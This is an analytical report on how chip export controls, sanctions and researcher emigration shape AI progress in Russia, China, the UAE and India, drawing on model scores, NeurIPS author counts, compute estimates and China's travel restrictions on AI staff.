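These comparisons are rough because scores depend heavily on the testing method. Sber reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 42.6% for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in its July model card but 64.7% in its November comparison, perhaps because it tested a later version that reasons before answering. Still, the evidence does not suggest that Russia's lag, measured in months, has grown since 2022. Russia has fallen much further behind in compute, and it remains fairly close to the leaders partly because Chinese companies publish so much of what they learn.

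### Chips through third countries

The United States and its allies restricted chip exports to Russia as soon as the invasion began, and Nvidia stopped selling there in March 2022. Russia cannot make substitutes. *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, by the Ukrainian think tank Kontur, explains that the most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and that Russia has no access to them. Kontur studied 106 Russian AI companies and institutions and concluded that a lack of hardware was the industry's main obstacle.

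Advanced chips have reached Russian developers anyway. Sber trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in a compact number format called FP8. Nvidia's A100 has no hardware for FP8 arithmetic, and the first Nvidia data-centre chip that has it, the H100, reached customers only after Nvidia had left the Russian market. Sber must therefore have imported newer chips through other countries, rented them abroad or found a non-Nvidia equivalent. Imports are most likely, since the deployment instructions for GigaChat 4 are written for users with 16 H100s.

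Kontur estimates that more than 6,000 companies have supplied Russia with about $4 billion worth of restricted chips since 2022. Most of these are presumably ordinary components for weapons and industry, so the total is a poor guide to Russia's AI hardware. India alone shipped $416 million worth of computers and servers to Russia in 2024. Russian buyers pay about twice the pre-war price for sanctioned electronics. If a server with eight H100s normally costs $300,000, spending the whole $416 million on such servers at double that price would have bought about 5,500 H100s. The world's largest AI data centre had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in June 2025.

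Russia's total stock of AI chips is harder to estimate. By CSET's figures, about a tenth of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, and Russia shares that tenth with Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else. GigaChat 4's main training run gives a lower limit. About 1,600 H100s could have completed it in three months if each sustained 400 trillion operations a second. Sber also needs chips for experiments and for serving users, so it must have several times that number or use them very sparingly.

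In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Sber and Yandex. The sites accounted for about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services soon returned, but full repairs could take up to six months, and Yandex permanently lost about 3% of the affected cloud customers' data. Sber still presented GigaChat 4, its largest project, the following month, though training may have ended before the strikes.

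The 11% covers data centres of every kind, and a damaged site may still contain working chips, so Russia probably lost less than 11% of its AI compute. But Sber and Yandex have to buy replacements through smugglers at double the price, while the German science departments that Waldinger studied could eventually buy new equipment on the open market. The Moscow Times reports that Russia's AI industry was short of chips and electricity even before the attack.

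### Money that buys less

Unnamed experts put the cost of developing Sber's new model at 4 to 6 billion roubles, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). That is about $47 million to $71 million at the autumn exchange rate, or roughly 1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Sber could afford far more, since its 2024 profit was about 1.6 trillion roubles, some 300 times the cost of the model.

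Sber had enough money to make GigaChat 4 larger. It could have paid for ten such projects, but it could not order ten times as many chips from Nvidia. Money was probably a tighter limit for everyone else. Russia's 2025 budget gave defence about a third of federal spending, which left less for universities and research institutes. To curb the inflation that came with war spending, the central bank raised its main interest rate to 21% in October 2024 and kept it there until June 2025.

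Smugglers' prices increase the amount a Russian buyer has to borrow, and high interest rates then apply to that larger sum. A cluster that costs $100 million in the United States would cost a Russian buyer about $200 million. Borrowing that much at 21% would cost $42 million in interest in the first year, compared with $7 million for an American company borrowing $100 million at 7%. Inflation reduces the real burden of a rouble loan, but chips lose value quickly, so a start-up would struggle to earn the money back in time.

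Foreign investment, which might have offered an alternative, stopped almost at once. The Nasdaq stock exchange halted trading in Yandex shares four days after the invasion, and Western funds could no longer invest in Russian start-ups. As a result, large-scale AI development in Russia now depends on a few rich companies and the state. The effects of losing foreign investment are hard to separate from those of emigration, because founders who needed foreign investors had to leave Russia to find them.

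### The people who remained

Estimates for 2022 suggest that up to a tenth of Russia's technology workers, and a larger share of the experienced ones, went abroad. No comparable count exists for the AI laboratories at Sber and Yandex, so the effect on them has to be inferred from their work.

The first GigaChat model that Sber released openly, a small model, shows little sign that Russia had lost most of the people who knew how to train models. Such a loss should be most obvious in small models, where Mertens and colleagues found that a developer's own methods matter most. On a test of general knowledge in English, GigaChat scored 63%, against 65% for a Llama model that used more than twice as many parameters per token. On the Russian version, GigaChat led by 58% to 54%. Google's Gemma, another small model, beat both in both languages.

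Sber's engineers also improved their methods later. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra was about 40% smaller than the model it replaced but had an average score of 60, up from 46. Sber says it designed the new combination of techniques itself, and keeping the training of such a model stable takes experienced people. Some of them may live abroad, since about a third of the emigrants surveyed in 2024 had kept their old jobs and worked remotely.

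This is reasonable evidence that Russia kept enough talent to build competent models, but it does not show that the departures were harmless. The people who left might have found the same improvements a year earlier, or better ones, and nobody can observe the models they would have built. Even small models now need a lot of compute. YandexGPT 5 Lite took about four times as much as YaLM. A disappointing small model could therefore result from a shortage of chips as well as skill.

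### What Sber and Yandex executives say

Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, told a company conference in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the gap would persist. Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026) quotes his explanation that the winners are those who can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a lot of compute. Compute is also the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's model of near-frontier experiments.

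Later that month Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, said at a security conference that unequal access to computing power would make Russia lag (Business FM, *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»*, 2026). Other participants expected the gap to widen. In October Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sber, told Vesti that Russia was about six months behind China and perhaps twelve behind the United States (*В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*, 2026). He blamed limited access to advanced chips.

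The admission that Russia lags is believable because these executives sell the models they were criticising, and the test scores are roughly consistent with it. Gref was more optimistic three months earlier at the St Petersburg economic forum, where, Business FM reported, he put Russia among the top five countries in AI and said the gap was shrinking. The forum exists to attract investors, so the September admission deserves more weight.

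Their explanation needs more caution. Blaming American chip policy is politically safe in Russia and supports a request for state help with hardware and electricity. Blaming emigration would mean criticising the war that caused it, which the head of a state-controlled bank is unlikely to do in public. Their silence about talent is therefore no evidence that talent is plentiful. But the small training runs, the doubled prices and Kontur's study also point to a shortage of chips, and Kontur has no wish to help Sber.

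Frolov also said that being behind lets Russian developers spend much less, because they can see what worked for others. This is true, but the saving lasts only while the leading developers keep publishing. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's administration, argued at Gref's conference that using models well was becoming more important than making them larger. That may be sensible advice for a country short of chips, and it also makes the shortage sound less serious.

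### The division of Yandex

The break-up of Yandex comes closest to showing what the same engineers could do with and without Western chips. Yandex's parent company was registered in the Netherlands and listed in New York. In July 2024 it finished selling its Russian business to Russian investors for 475 billion roubles, about $5 billion at the time and far less than the business was worth. The parent kept a data centre in Finland, several smaller foreign businesses and about 1,300 staff, many of them engineers who had left Russia. It renamed itself Nebius and began renting out AI computing power.

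Nebius could buy from Nvidia and raise money in New York. In December 2024 it raised $700 million from investors including Nvidia, and in September 2025 Microsoft signed a $17.4 billion contract with it. The Russian company kept the Yandex name, the search engine, tens of millions of users and most of a workforce of more than 20,000. It also kept the old chips but could not legally buy new ones.

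The contrast suggests that Russian-trained engineers became much more valuable once they had chips and capital. They had built large data centres for Yandex, and almost the same work abroad attracted contracts that no Russian company could have signed. Keeping most of the people also seems not to have been enough for the Russian half, since Yandex's head of AI development expects to fall behind for lack of compute.

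However, Nebius gained chips, capital, foreign customers and freedom from sanctions all at once in the division, so its growth cannot be credited to any one of them. It also entered a market in which almost anyone with Nvidia chips found buyers. The American company CoreWeave, which had no Yandex engineers, grew even faster in the same business. The staff also did not divide at random, as they would have in an experiment. Those who left were willing to emigrate and had skills that a cloud company wanted, so they may have been stronger than average.

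Nobody can compare the two companies' models to see which team did better, also because Nebius mainly rents out computers, while Yandex trains models for its own products. A fair test would need two more groups of Yandex engineers, one that emigrated without getting more chips and one that stayed and could still buy them. The second group would be the most informative about Russia, but sanctions made it impossible.

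### Bendett's forecast

Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military technology, argued in *Russia’s Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* (15 April 2022) that sanctions and brain drain had hit Russia's high-tech economy hard and that the effects might last for years.

He was right about how long the effects would last. More than four years later, Russian companies still pay double for chips, many of the emigrants are still abroad, and Microsoft's late 2025 list of seven countries with frontier-level models did not include Russia. The boom did not survive, if it meant foreign investment and a growing place in world AI research.

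Russia continued to produce its own language models. Yandex released YaLM ten weeks after Bendett's forecast, and Sber has since trained models with many times more compute. Bendett had claimed in his title only that the boom "may not" survive, and he probably could not have foreseen how much Chinese developers would publish, which made it far cheaper to follow the leaders.

It is impossible to tell from the outcome whether sanctions or brain drain did more damage, because Bendett predicted harm from both and both happened. The evidence on chips is stronger, but chips are also easier to observe, since training figures reflect missing data centres but not missing researchers.

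### Drones that choose targets

Russia has done much better in military AI, where Bendett's two problems matter less. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to its operator picked a target in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) writes that it may be the first Russian drone to select and attack a target entirely on its own. He argues that Russia developed this capability by investing in narrow uses of AI while it lagged in general-purpose models.

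Kontur wrote in October, more than three months after the strike, that no fully autonomous Russian drones were known. The disagreement is probably about what counts as fully autonomous, since people still choose where to send such a drone even if its software picks the final target. Kontur lists at least eight Russian drone types that can recognise targets or guide themselves in the last part of the flight, and counts 34 Russian developers of AI for drones, ground robots and other weapons.

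The Zaporizhzhia drone carried a commercial Nvidia minicomputer that Russia is not supposed to be able to buy, according to Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026). One small computer per drone is enough because recognising a vehicle in video takes far less computation than running a large language model. Training also takes comparatively little computation. AlexNet needed only two video-game cards in 2012, and engineers can now start from public vision models and add images from the battlefield.

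Export controls work poorly against such small quantities. Companies worldwide buy these minicomputers for robots and cameras, and a smuggler can carry dozens in a suitcase. GigaChat 4 needs 16 H100s just to answer questions, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in one place with a large electricity supply. A smuggling network that can equip a drone factory may still be far from able to supply a frontier data centre.

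The work also needs fewer rare specialists. A drone company needs people who can adapt known methods, make them run on a weak processor and keep them working when the enemy jams the signal. These skills are demanding, but many ordinary computer-vision engineers have them. Kontur found 12 universities and research institutes working on military AI. Losing several hundred experienced language-model researchers would do little to stop that work.

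Anna Nadibaidze, who studies military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, told Meduza that Russia still trails Ukraine in this field but that this does not make it less of a threat. A drone killing three civilians gives little reason to think its software can tell soldiers from bystanders. Russia has succeeded in putting cheap, adequate AI into large numbers of weapons, despite the emigration of 2022 and the chip bans.

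## China, where more researchers stay and chips are scarce

Russia lost engineers and access to chips within weeks of each other in 2022, so the effects are hard to separate. By contrast, more of the AI researchers educated at Chinese universities now work in China, while the United States has made advanced chips harder for Chinese companies to get. This makes China a better place to see how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, although its developers have also learned a great deal from American models.

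### Where the authors of AI papers work

*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, is the most detailed count of these researchers. The Carnegie Endowment published it in September 2026. It draws on the 2025 papers at NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, which accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors that year. For about 40% of those authors, the report records where they took their first degree and where they now work. The sample was 10,280 people, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

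| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China, among those with a first degree from China (retention rate) | 57% | 69% |

The share of authors working in China grew because China educated more of the world's authors and kept more of those it educated. Authors educated and working in China rose from 26% of the total in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. If the retention rate had stayed at 57%, the 2025 figure would have been about 32%, so roughly half of the increase came from more people staying.

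The 2022 figures come from a much smaller random sample, so a difference of two or three points could be chance, but the main changes are far larger. The Economist counted NeurIPS authors itself and found that 51% of those in 2025 had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019. It also found that nearly 70% of those with Chinese first degrees had stayed, as City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports. Both counts use the same conference, so their agreement is good evidence that Ma and Yang counted correctly, but it can't show that NeurIPS authors represent AI researchers in general.

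Ma and Yang also report a "net loss" of 1,729 researchers for China in 2025 and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States. The study's other figures show that each number is the difference between how many authors in the sample took their first degree in the country and how many worked there. About 5,900 had a Chinese first degree and about 4,170 worked in China. The numbers therefore don't measure moves during the year, and someone who emigrated in 2005 counts as much as someone who left last spring. Scaled up to all 25,677 authors, China's gap would be about 4,300 people.

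Few researchers come from abroad to fill this gap. The same figures imply that only around 100 of the 4,170 authors working in China took their first degree elsewhere. The United States had 30 Chinese-educated authors for every American-educated author in China, down from 46 in 2022. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers foreigners large research grants, but it has struggled to recruit them, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

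Almost a third of the authors educated in China work elsewhere, but Chinese models are still close behind the frontier. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in mid-2023. Test scores understate the gap once the leading model is close to full marks, so the lag in time is more informative. The estimates Anton Frolov of Sber gave for Russia's lag imply that China is about six months behind the United States.

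Net emigration cannot determine a country's AI capability by itself, because new graduates can more than replace the researchers who leave. Chinese universities awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States. The number of researchers who remain matters more for domestic AI than the balance of arrivals and departures, and more NeurIPS authors now work in China than in any other country.

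### Researchers who do not publish

Conference papers are a poor measure of talent at the leading companies, which keep their newest methods secret. An engineer who spends 2025 training a frontier model at OpenAI may publish nothing that year, while a doctoral student with a few graphics cards may publish three papers. Google employed the most sampled authors in 2022, but by 2025 Peking University did. Google can still build AI, so part of the change probably reflects what its staff are allowed to publish. If American companies have become more secretive than Chinese universities, the fall in the American share from 46% to 34% overstates the shift in talent.

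Lists of the people behind particular models differ widely in how many have ties to China. About 42% of NeurIPS authors working in the United States have a Chinese first degree. A leaked list put the share of people from China in the first team of Meta's Superintelligence Labs at 50%, but The Economist found that only 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had any degree from a Chinese university, 凤凰网 reports. GPT-5's long contributor list may include many people who did no research. Still, the share in a conference sample can clearly be far from the share at a single laboratory.

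Counting leavers and stayers also does not show where people did their best work. Kaiming He earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so he adds to China's net loss. But he developed ResNet, a method for training much deeper neural networks, at a Microsoft laboratory in Beijing. By Nature's count, the ResNet paper is the most cited of this century. Developers everywhere used the method because He and his colleagues published it, and those in China could still use it after he moved to America.

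### Few of the earlier emigrants have returned

Established researchers returning home account for little of the increase in retention. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 Chinese researchers who worked for American organisations and had papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA. The increase must therefore come mostly from younger researchers who never left China or who went home soon after studying abroad.

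Ma gives two reasons why researchers stay. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, now offer good jobs at home, and American visa restrictions since 2020 have kept out some Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. The Carnegie figures cannot show which reason matters more. If jobs are the main reason, China should keep its researchers for as long as its AI companies do well, but if visas are, a change in American policy could lead many of them to go abroad again.

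### The people who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek publishes unusually full lists of authors, so researchers can trace the careers of the people behind a model near the frontier. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to do this for the company's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201 of the 223 authors. Of these, 111 had belonged only to Chinese institutions, and 49 had belonged to an American one at some point, usually for just a year.

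Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. Among the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% were by then in China. China can evidently produce many of the people a near-frontier developer needs without sending them abroad.

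DeepSeek's most important researchers, however, had more foreign experience. Only 10 of the 31 who appear on all seven papers never left China. The 80 authors with an American affiliation were also the most cited, with an average of 4,108 citations each. Age may explain some of this, since older researchers have had more time to travel and collect citations. But if even half of the difference reflects skill, time spent abroad helped DeepSeek a lot.

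Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions have a retention problem because they train researchers who then leave. Their data can't support this, because they started with people who worked on DeepSeek's models, and almost anyone in that group with American experience was bound to have gone back to China. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in the United States, which is the right way to measure how often Chinese researchers leave, and found that 87% stayed.

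OpenAlex also tends to confuse people who share a name, and many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. The 2025 study lists DeepSeek authors with current posts at a children's hospital in Boston and at a drug company, which is possible but odd. Mix-ups like these would give some researchers foreign careers they never had. Conversely, an author who took a master's degree abroad but published nothing there would be wrongly counted as never having left China. The share who never left is probably about half, but the data are not reliable enough to report it to a decimal place.

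### A sixth of the compute for each researcher

CSET estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute and China has 15%. Dividing these shares by each country's share of NeurIPS authors gives the United States about six times as much compute per author as China. The ratio is crude because most authors do not work for the companies that own the chips, but the compute and author estimates would both have to be badly wrong for the gap to disappear.

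The gap is wider at the largest sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips need more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites exaggerates the national gap, which is about fivefold by CSET's figures, but it is a better guide to the largest training run that a developer in each country could attempt in one place.

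Chinese developers have eased the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which did not require importing them. The United States moved to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

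Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article cites unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot check how Moonshot arrived at the figure. The company might also benefit from a gloomy forecast if it wants the government to give it priority for Huawei's chips. But the estimate is plausible for a developer that does much of its training on rented foreign machines, and it suggests that Moonshot's managers do not think their researchers could make up for the loss.

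The rule could be a useful natural experiment because it takes away compute without moving any researchers. If Moonshot kept the same staff and its releases slowed, the loss of chips would be the obvious explanation, except that the American government is trying to cut off something else at the same time.

### Learning from American models

Chinese models may also be close behind the frontier because developers trained them on the answers of American models. In this process, called distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common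 and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). That defense doesn't establish how much Chinese companies use it. In the same article, an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. The official's government uses the accusation to justify further restrictions, and the other two may have their own reasons to play it down.

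In September, China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA, which cites the technology site Gizmodo. A company could do that to collect training data, or to give customers better answers than its own model could.

Distillation would make up for missing chips more than for missing people. An American company has already paid for thousands of experiments on how to make its model reason well, and the model's replies reflect some of what the company learned. A Chinese developer that trains on those replies can skip some of the experiments, but it still needs engineers who can choose the questions, filter the replies and train a large model. If this is how Chinese companies have kept up with a fraction of the compute, their success is weaker evidence of the power of talent than it first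 appears.

Distillation can't be the whole explanation. A model's replies do not show how its developers designed it, so distillation could not have given DeepSeek the method for handling very long texts that Sber later borrowed for GigaChat 4. DeepSeek's engineers worked on problems that a shortage of chips made urgent, and other developers adopted their solutions. Distillation also works only on models that are already available, so a company that relied on it alone would always be behind the developers of those models.

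If American companies get better at blocking distillation, it should become clearer how much each factor contributes. Chinese models would fall further behind if distillation mattered most, but the gap would barely change if the official was wrong. However, the data-centre rule starts in the same autumn, so either the rule or the blocking could cause a wider gap.

### Passports, Manus and travel permits

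Beijing has long restricted foreign travel by managers of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields, and in 2025 it began to treat private AI companies similarly. Early that year the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had warned leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. The officials feared that the entrepreneurs might leak technical information, that American companies might buy valuable technology, or that the American government might detain someone as a bargaining chip.

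In March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek's R1 model startled investors worldwide, the company's employees began handing their passports over to it. According to The Next Web, the official reason was that they might have access to state or commercial secrets. It is unclear whether the company or the government decided to collect the passports.

The next case involved founders who had already left China. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta bought it for $2 billion in 2025. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials asked them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders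 From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to three unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times.

In April the government demanded that Meta undo the purchase, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). Later that month the planning agency and other departments told Moonshot, ByteDance and other AI companies not to accept American investment without permission.

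Bloomberg, again citing unnamed people, reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had begun to require some AI specialists at private companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any foreign trip (the opening of the report is in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026)). This was the broadest restriction and applied to founders and executives as well as researchers, but nobody has published the criteria.

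A second Bloomberg report, on 28 September, said that the spouses and children of some senior people in AI and chip companies now also needed permission to go abroad, even briefly. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, adds that this is not a complete ban, that it may not apply to every restricted person's family, and that Beijing plans to add more people over time. The rule is presumably meant to stop researchers from staying abroad after a business trip, which is easier to do if their family is abroad too.

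One measure is set out in an official regulation on entering and leaving China, which the government published on 31 July and which took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) provides an English version. The commerce ministry and other departments can now bar citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger "industrial security or technological security". The authorities must normally give written reasons, but can withhold them if an explanation might affect national security.

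The regulation is narrower than the practice Bloomberg described. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that it creates no general system of exit permits and that officials may not stop someone merely because of their job or employer. If so, the permits for AI staff must rest on some other rule or on informal pressure. But the lawyers advise companies to review any case in which a core team moves abroad or an employee joins a foreign competitor, and warn that even a conversation could count as exporting technology. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how far the powers reach only after officials had used them (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

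### What China gains by holding people

Western governments paid Soviet weapons scientists to stay where they were, while China has mostly relied on permits to keep its AI researchers from leaving. China has a stronger reason to keep its researchers than Russia had in 2022, because China's most likely rival also has the most chips.

The production function makes the reason clearer. Suppose that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and that China has a sixth as much compute per researcher as the United States. If 10% of its researchers left, China's research output would fall by only about 1.6%, since those who stayed would have more chips each. An equal proportional loss would cost the United States 5.3%. By the same logic, a researcher who moved from Beijing to San Francisco would add much more there than China lost. A government that cares mainly about its position relative to the United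 States may want to prevent the move even if it could manage perfectly well without the person. (If σ is 2, China would lose about 7% of its output and would have a simpler reason to hold on to its people.)

Permits might also work by only delaying departures. Knowledge of particular methods goes out of date so quickly that a year's delay makes much of what a foreign employer wanted to learn less valuable. And Manus showed Beijing that a whole company could leave at once, with its staff, methods and future profits going to an American buyer.

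However, the travel permits protect only what companies have not already published. DeepSeek has published its main methods and model weights, which anyone in California can use. Staff could still reveal unpublished know-how, but they could also do that in a video call, so restricting travel protects it only partly. The Next Web points out that enforcement will become harder if the restrictions spread from a few DeepSeek employees to several thousand researchers.

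### What it might cost

China's retention rate had already reached 69% in a study of 2025 authors, before most private companies were under any reported restriction. Better jobs and American visa policy had raised it. Ma, the source of these figures, told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that for keeping talent "carrots are more important than sticks".

The new restrictions could deter established researchers abroad from returning to China, but by headcount this loss looks small. Ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers returned in six years, a little under 2% a year. Carnegie's sample contains about 1,800 Chinese-educated authors who work abroad, so about 30 would return each year at that rate. Even if the restrictions deterred all of them, China could make up the loss by keeping fewer than 1% of the authors now working there from leaving.

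Headcount is the wrong measure if returnees are much better than average, as the citations of DeepSeek's authors suggest. The calculation also leaves out students. A young researcher finishing a doctorate in America is choosing where to begin a career, and is far more likely to go home than someone who has a house and ten years at Google. But new graduates must now consider that a good job in Beijing could mean needing permission to attend a conference or to send a child to study abroad.

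The restrictions may also make some people leave sooner, because they apply to researchers who have become important and not yet to talented students. According to InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg report, Bloomberg expected that Chinese specialists with international ambitions might have to choose early in their careers between staying and going. If the retention rate in Carnegie's sample fell by one percentage point, China would have about 60 fewer authors, twice the number of established researchers who return each year.

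Founders face a different calculation because they need investors and eventually a buyer or a stock-market listing. Moving to Singapore did not protect the founders of Manus once they agreed to attend a meeting in Beijing. Some start-ups have responded as the government wanted. According to The Next Web, Moonshot and several others were considering moving their legal headquarters back to mainland China, partly because companies registered abroad expected more trouble listing at home. Other founders might decide it is safer to set up abroad from the start, hire outside China and stay away.

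None of this has yet appeared in data. Passport records don't include decisions not to return, and most of the researchers who will publish at the next few NeurIPS conferences chose their jobs before the restrictions began. The first sign would probably be a fall in the number of new doctoral graduates going home. American visa policy could hide that fall, because graduates who cannot get permission to work in the United States may have to return to China whatever the rules there.

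## Other countries that have one input and lack another

China has plenty of AI researchers but too few chips. The United Arab Emirates has chips and money but few researchers of its own. India has long trained more good researchers than it could equip. Canada and France had leading researchers before they had large AI companies. Comparing these countries gives a rough idea of which inputs a country can do without or buy abroad.

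A high retention rate alone does not put a country near the frontier. The Carnegie Endowment found that 89% of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference who had an American first degree worked in the United States. The equivalent rate was 77% for South Korea, 69% for China and 60% for Europe. South Korea keeps a larger share of its researchers than China does, but China has far more researchers and is closer to the frontier. South Korean graduates can also work for large technology companies at home, such as Samsung and Naver, so a strong industry may cause high retention as well as result from it. The European rate probably overstates retention in individual countries, because an Italian who moves to Germany presumably counts as having stayed.

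### The United Arab Emirates hires its researchers

Nearly nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, and the government has recruited AI researchers much as it recruits other skilled workers. In 2019 it founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Its president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. In May 2025 MBZUAI founded the Institute of Foundation Models, which works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026). The institute can therefore employ people who would not move to the Gulf, and migration figures would not count them.

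The state pays for much of this work. In 2024 a government research council pledged $300 million to Falcon, a separate family of open models, according to TII's *The UAE's big bet on openness is paying off*. Buying the chips requires American permission. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, the leading Emirati AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are much faster than H100s.

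MBZUAI released Jais, an Arabic model, in 2023 and the larger K2-65B in 2024, according to The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system to rival OpenAI* (2025). It built its 2025 reasoning model, K2 Think, by adapting Alibaba's Qwen. In September 2026 the institute released K2 Horizon, a family of six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them per token.

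The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an "Intelligence Index". K2 Horizon scored 47, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Meta's latest model scored 62 the same week and came third. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, one of the two models ahead of it, scored 63, according to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 5 vs K2-V2*.

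China's best open models were also ahead of K2 Horizon. In IFM's own comparison, published in *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, K2 Horizon scored lower than the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on most tests, including Humanity's Last Exam (32% against 41%) and a set of hard physics problems (9% against 21%). GLM 5.2 is twice as large, which accounts for some of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, K2 Horizon had passed the score OpenAI's GPT-5 reached about a year earlier.

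The scores call for some caution because MBZUAI paid Artificial Analysis to assess the earlier K2 Think, according to the Financial Times' *UAE launches ‘sovereign’ open AI model to counter Chinese rivals*. But the weights of K2 Horizon are public, so anyone with enough chips can repeat the tests. The training data would be more useful to developers in other countries. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Abu Dhabi AI Institute Releases Fully Open-Source Models With Training Data, Code* (2026) reports that Xing told Reuters the release included the data, but the institute's model page lists it as still to come.

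The UAE got this close in about seven years without first educating a generation of its own researchers. It still needed talent, so it hired people whose training other countries had paid for. They may leave more easily than citizens would, especially if the United States stopped approving chip sales.

### India gets some chips

The Carnegie Endowment found that India's share of NeurIPS authors fell by 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and that no Indian institution was in the top 30 in either year. The conference grew substantially, so the number of Indian authors may still have risen. The share of Indian talent working in the United States also fell. That could mean more Indians stayed at home, but China's rapid growth would also have reduced the Indian share of American posts.

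India's main response is the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, or about $1.2 billion when the cabinet approved it in 2024. It subsidises chips that researchers and companies rent from private suppliers. Fourteen companies have won bids to supply the chips and will probably offer capacity to foreign firms too, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Some of the chips in India may therefore not be used for Indian research.

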